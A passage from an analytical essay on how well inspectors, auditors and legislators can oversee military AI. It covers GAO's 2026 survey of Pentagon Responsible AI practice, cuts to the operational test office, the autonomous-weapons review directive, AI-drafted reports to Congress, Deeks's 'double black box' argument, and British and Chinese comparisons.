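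In one of Wood and Rebera's examples, software flags an unarmed man as a threat, and a guard sees on video that he has no weapon. The guard can correct the software because he can check the facts himself. An officer reviewing a name from Lavender may be unable to do so, and good character will not help him judge whether the score is right. Officers also need feedback to correct their intuition, but they seldom learn after a strike whether the target was correctly identified. The officers and officials in Friedman's survey were far too certain of their quick judgments. Wood and Rebera's argument is stronger for deciding whether to attack a correctly identified target, because that decision depends less on knowing how the software identified it.

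### Whether machine learning suits command at all

Some critics would keep machine learning out of command altogether, for both moral and technical reasons. Lushenko, for example, writes that only human leaders can judge whether a military aim is worth soldiers' lives. The technical objection is that a Go program can play itself millions of times under the same rules as a real match, but nobody knows the rules of the next war, so what a program learns by winning a million simulated wars may not apply to a real one.

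The best reply is that command includes a lot of routine work. According to a RUSI paper on trust in AI, armed forces still use too many people for tasks that technology can do better and faster. Staffs forecast fuel use and plan convoys every day, and they soon learn whether they were right, so machine learning can suit that work even if it is a poor guide to starting or ending a war. But routine work is hard to separate from major decisions. A general who makes the final decision may be choosing among three plans that software drafted, without seeing the ones it left out.

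## Whether inspectors and legislators can still see inside military AI

Officers usually have to take headquarters' word that an AI system has passed its trials. Headquarters, ministers and legislators depend in turn on the bodies that check those trials. In the United States, these include the Pentagon's AI office, its operational test office, inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

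GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, is the most detailed recent public account of how the Pentagon oversees its AI. It compares the department's practice with the department's own principles for "Responsible AI". A 2021 memo set out six, covering matters such as oversight, testing and the monitoring of systems in use. They are weaker than rules; Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, called them something the department "has signaled that should be implemented", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The Pentagon adopted the principles partly because it expected officers to use AI sooner if they trusted it.

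### Ten officials, ten projects

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025 and asked each about one AI project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes from the survey, lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, two intelligence agencies, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, and the agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction. The projects included target recognition and AI agents.

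Six officials said their offices had identified risks in using their system in operations, and four said they had not. Four reported that no requirement for their project matched the department's principles. Seven expected someone to monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment, and three did not know. Nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps to define that oversight. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* gives the fullest account of these answers.

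The six officials who had identified risks may be less worrying than those who had found none. Every system has some risk in operations, so an official who has found none may have a harmless project, an unfinished one, or one that nobody has examined closely. In GAO's earlier cyber audit, the officials who felt most secure were sometimes those without test results. The three who did not know about monitoring are also hard to interpret. Czyz said that some of the projects were at an early stage, when their managers might not yet have planned for deployment. But if managers leave monitoring until later, their contracts may not give them the data they need.

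GAO warned that its ten cases cannot be used to estimate how common these problems are across the department. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. GAO did not choose its cases at random, so even that range is unreliable. The officials were also describing their own projects, so they had some reason to be generous. The survey shows that such gaps exist in projects the services and agencies were willing to discuss with an auditor. GAO asked about oversight and did not test the software, so the survey cannot show whether any of the ten systems works.

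The number of AI uses in the Pentagon is uncertain too. It had counted 378 by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. GAO gives Maven as an example of a single "use", and a total this low must leave out most of the agents that staff build for themselves on GenAI.mil. Most federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses, but the Pentagon is exempt, so outsiders know the total but not which uses it includes.

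### Who does the checking

The AI office sets policy on Responsible AI and leaves the services and agencies to carry it out. Its Responsible AI Division is meant to help them assess, test and monitor their systems. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for this work, including an ethicist, but the office had filled three by February 2026. The staff's job is to supply methods and advice, and even ten people could not examine 378 projects themselves. Officials in the survey said that more access to people who knew the guidelines would help them.

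The services and agencies were supposed to share what they learned through a Responsible AI Working Council, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials at the AI office said they had been busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four organisations told GAO that they had problems during those months that the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was designing its own oversight and struggled to find out what others had done. The council has since met again, but it still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets.

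In 2022 the department planned 64 actions to put its principles into practice, and 29 remained unfinished in April 2026. The count is crude because appointing an official and developing a new way to test software each count as one action. Naming people to lead the other actions was among the first the department completed.

| Task | Begun or recommended | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Define which offices do what on AI | GAO recommended it in March 2022 | Pentagon expects to finish by April 2027 |
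| Complete the 64 actions | 2022 | 29 unfinished in April 2026 |
| Fill the ten Responsible AI posts | 2023 | Three filled in February 2026 |
| Assign responsibility for identifying the AI workforce | GAO recommended it in 2023 | Pentagon expects to finish by the end of March 2027 |
| Write a charter for the working council | Council began in 2021 | None by 22 October 2026 |

The first row comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), whose web page tracks the recommendation. The fourth row matters because the department cannot easily tell whether it has enough people who understand AI if nobody is responsible for identifying them. The department's inspector general, DoD OIG, also found that the AI office was late in issuing its policy and that the delay had caused confusion between the office and the chief information officer.

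Reorganisation explains some of this. The office's predecessor reported to the chief information officer from 2018. The office itself reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department moved it under the official in charge of research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the predecessor, said the move signalled to the force that AI was not a priority. Supporters replied that it would bring research and deployment closer together. Shanahan's prediction looks wrong about adoption, given how many people now use Maven and GenAI.mil. The drawback for oversight is that the office that promotes careful use now answers to Emil Michael, a leading advocate of rapid adoption.

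The Pentagon agreed by email to GAO's two recommendations, to write the charter and to deal with the staffing shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication, too soon to prove much. Its officials had earlier said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the restructuring, which is better evidence of what will happen. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had argued in January that moving too slowly on military AI was a greater danger than imperfect alignment. In his strategy that month, he also directed the department to use models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications, and described this as part of Responsible AI. An official who reports in 2027 that his project follows the department's principles could therefore mean something different from what those principles meant in the 2021 memo.

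Congress can order the department to carry out the older recommendations, and GAO suggested that it do so. On 21 September, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote of "growing concern" that agencies had put acceleration ahead of governance, according to Military Times.

### The operational test office

Since 1983, Congress has relied on the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, to learn whether weapons work. It created the office because the services were testing their weapons inadequately and legislators were not getting the information they needed (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). The office's staff approve test plans, watch the trials and write their own assessment, which a programme manager cannot edit. They do not run most of the tests themselves.

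On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test and evaluation office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), referred to "redundant" work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. Published figures for the cut differ because sources count different things. The staff numbers below come from DefenseScoop, and the authorised posts come from GAO's audit of the office, as reported in Scanlon's *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

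| What is counted | Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Civilians employed | 82 | 30 | 63% |
| All staff, civilian and military | 94 | 45 | 52% |

The number of programmes the office oversees fell as well, from 251 to 152, according to the news site Lebanon24, which summarises an article in Responsible Statecraft. Each civilian employee had about three programmes before the cut and has about five now. That workload is manageable when the programmes are for equipment like trucks, but harder when a system's software changes every few weeks. The office had already complained in its report for 2024 that testers lacked expertise in AI.

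GAO's audit, published on 30 June 2026, found gaps in expertise among the remaining staff and warned of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls". Scanlon reports no confirmed case in which the cuts had let a faulty weapon through. This is only mildly reassuring, because most weapons take years to get from testing to combat, and the office that would normally record a missed fault is the one whose staff was cut. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* accepted that a smaller office might get weapons into service faster, which would be a benefit if the weapons work.

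The department also cut its civilian workforce, losing more than 78,000 employees in 2025, about 10 percent of the total. GAO found that it had not consistently analysed the consequences (MeriTalk's *GAO*), which is an ordinary failure of self-assessment.

In the summer of 2026 the test office also took its annual reports off its public website, including the assessments that revealed how poorly the Air Force had tested its planning software. Readers now need a Pentagon identity card to open the reports. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official explained that enemies could use AI to assemble the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. This concern has some merit, because many harmless facts can add up to a revealing picture, and a language model can collect them easily. But the reports had been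 public for years, so foreign intelligence services surely have copies of the old ones. The restriction will mainly affect future reports and the outsiders who read them for Congress, such as journalists, retired engineers and budget analysts.

Legislators should still receive the reports, but they have small staffs and often learn what to ask from outside experts. Lebanon24 adds that the Pentagon stopped GAO from publishing a report on the F-35 fighter by marking it as controlled information, and that the Biden administration had earlier tried to mark the test office's reports the same way but gave in to public pressure.

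### The review of autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets a stricter check for autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Under the version issued in January 2023, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before its development formally begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before the forces receive it. The reviewers must be satisfied that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that realistic tests have shown the weapon behaves as intended. After a software change, testers must check that the weapon's safety features still work.

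If officials follow it, this procedure would address several of the failures in earlier cases, because they must examine the whole weapon, including its crew, twice. But the review leaves out most of the AI discussed here. Maven recommends targets and a person approves them, so it is not an autonomous weapon under the directive, even if the person looks only briefly. Neither is software that drafts plans. The directive also exempts some weapons that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast for a crew to handle, as long as an operator supervises them. The Patriot in automatic mode seems to qualify for this exemption, despite its record in 2003.

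In an urgent case, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. The Pentagon does not publish the reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how often the reviewers have refused a weapon or asked for more tests. Since the end of 2024, the law has required periodic reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The senior reviewers are busy and rely on test results that others prepare, and the test office now has fewer staff to prepare or question those results. The reviewers may also have more weapons to consider, because in September 2026 Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare.

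### What the contracts allow

An inspector's ability to examine a model often depends on a contract signed years earlier. An Air Force official told GAO that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny. A Marine Corps official complained that the tools for checking AI against the principles were not available on classified networks, where many of the most sensitive systems run.

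GAO found in 2023 that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases by four federal agencies, including four by the Pentagon, and reviewed 44 contracts and agreements. None of the agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases, and officials said their policies did not require it. Useful lessons would include which contract terms secured the right to data or proper tests. A buyer who learns after signing that he cannot inspect the training data could warn the next buyer, but he is not required to record the problem. The Pentagon agreed to change its policy.

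GAO chose this sample for variety too, so it does not show how many contracts lack such terms. It does suggest that some of the opacity comes from purchasing, since a supplier can hand over test records, describe its training data and announce updates if the contract requires it.

### Reports to Congress written with AI

Legislators also learn about the forces from reports the Pentagon must write by law. The number of these reports rose from about 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures cited in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026). Michael said in June 2026 that an official could load the relevant papers into an AI tool and get a draft in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. Another official, Jacob Glassman, asked a short-staffed team to produce a report with GenAI.mil. About a week later, the team told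 him it was the best report they had written in five years.

The 1,400 reports would occupy about 140 people full-time if each took 200 hours, and three or four if each took five. Many of these reports are routine, few people read them closely, and officials could spend the time saved on checking facts. So the practice may well be harmless or even helpful in most cases.

Writing a report was also a way of finding things out, and that may be lost when a model drafts it. An officer who has to explain in his own words why a missile is late will call the programme office when the explanation makes no sense. A model that works from "all the papers" reproduces their errors and may hide a contradiction that would have made a person suspicious. Neither official gave a measure of accuracy, and the praise Glassman repeated came from the team that had written the report. GAO could test the practice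 fairly easily by taking twenty reports written with a model and twenty written without one, then checking a sample of statements from each against the original records.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, makes the best-known argument that AI will defeat this kind of oversight. *The Double Black Box* (2025) starts from the secrecy of national security agencies. Because the public cannot watch them, it relies on others to do so, such as congressional committees, inspectors general, courts and the government's own lawyers. These overseers mostly work by making officials explain themselves. But an official who has relied on a machine-learning system may be unable to give the real reason for a decision, because he does not know it. Overseers who get past the first black box, secrecy, face a second, the AI system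 itself. Deeks fears that unlawful or incompetent decisions will then go unnoticed, even by people with every clearance.

Lavender illustrates her point. A legislator who asked why the army had put a particular man on its list could learn the man's score and some of the information behind it, but nobody could tell the legislator with certainty how the software had weighed that information.

The main reply is that outsiders with security clearances have overseen complicated weapons for decades without understanding every part. Kistiakowsky found the main faults of the nuclear war plan in three days. GAO's auditors read classified reports of cyber tests, and chose the cases for their study of purchasing from a classified list of more than 200 Pentagon AI activities. In 2006 the JASON group, scientists who advise the government on secret matters, reviewed the weapons laboratories' work on how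 plutonium ages and concluded that the cores of most American warheads should last at least a century. Congress needed to know whether the evidence was sound, and it could learn that from the review without understanding the physics.

The same approach can work on a machine-learning system if someone knows the right answers, and the inspector doesn't need to look at the network's weights. Suppose a missile detector like the Air Force's is normally right 90 percent of the time, and an inspector checks ten of its detections at random each week and raises the alarm if six or fewer are correct. While the detector is working normally, he will raise a false alarm about one week in eighty. If its accuracy drops to 25 percent, he has a more than 99 percent chance of noticing in the first week.

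This takes staff to do the checking, records to check, and a way to find out what was really in each picture. In war there is often no way to find that out, and for a list of suspected militants there may never be one, so Deeks's argument is strongest there. It is also strong for systems that change often, since a supplier can replace a model overnight, whereas plutonium ages slowly. But the gaps that GAO found in October were simpler. Three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems, seven posts were vacant, and a council had stopped meeting. Better methods for explaining neural networks would not have fixed any of these. The evidence so far points more to the first box, and to a shortage of people to look inside it, than to the second.

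### Britain and China

There is much less evidence from other countries. In November 2024 the British Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication 936, its rules for what it calls dependable AI. The rules apply to AI throughout the ministry, including decision-support systems that the American directive on autonomous weapons leaves out. They also require each part of the ministry to name senior officers accountable for the responsible use of AI. As written, the rules are broader than the American arrangement, but no public audit comparable to GAO's survey has tested whether British project teams follow them. A House of Lords committee took evidence on AI in weapons in 2023 and urged the government to "proceed with caution", but it had to work mainly from public testimony.

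British auditors have been effective on conventional equipment. The National Audit Office reported in 2022 that the army had received 26 of its 589 Ajax armoured vehicles after the ministry had paid the manufacturer £3.2 billion. Noise and vibration in the vehicle had harmed soldiers during trials. A lawyer, Clive Sheldon, reviewed the affair for the ministry and found in 2023 that warnings had been slow to reach senior officials and ministers. Ajax shows that the British system can expose problems that were slow to reach the top, though only some years later. Soldiers could also feel the fault in Ajax themselves, whereas a classifier that fails in fog gives its users no such sign.

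China has no independent auditor that publishes on its armed forces, but its military press criticises commanders bluntly. Since about 2015 the *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper, has repeated a slogan, the "five incapables", according to which some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. Dennis Blasko, a former American military attaché in Beijing, collected such passages in a 2019 article for War on the Rocks and read them as a sign of real doubt among senior leaders. In 2024 Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI and found that military and industry researchers worried about poor data, inadequate testing and systems that commanders could not trust.

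These writings are evidence against the idea that an authoritarian army never admits weakness, but they are poor evidence of how well its leaders understand their forces. The Communist Party uses such slogans to demand harder training and more loyalty, and a writer who criticizes "some commanders" without naming a unit takes little risk. The researchers whom Bresnick read may also have wanted funding to work on the problems they described. Foreigners see only what the censors allow, and they have no Chinese test reports or audits to compare it with.
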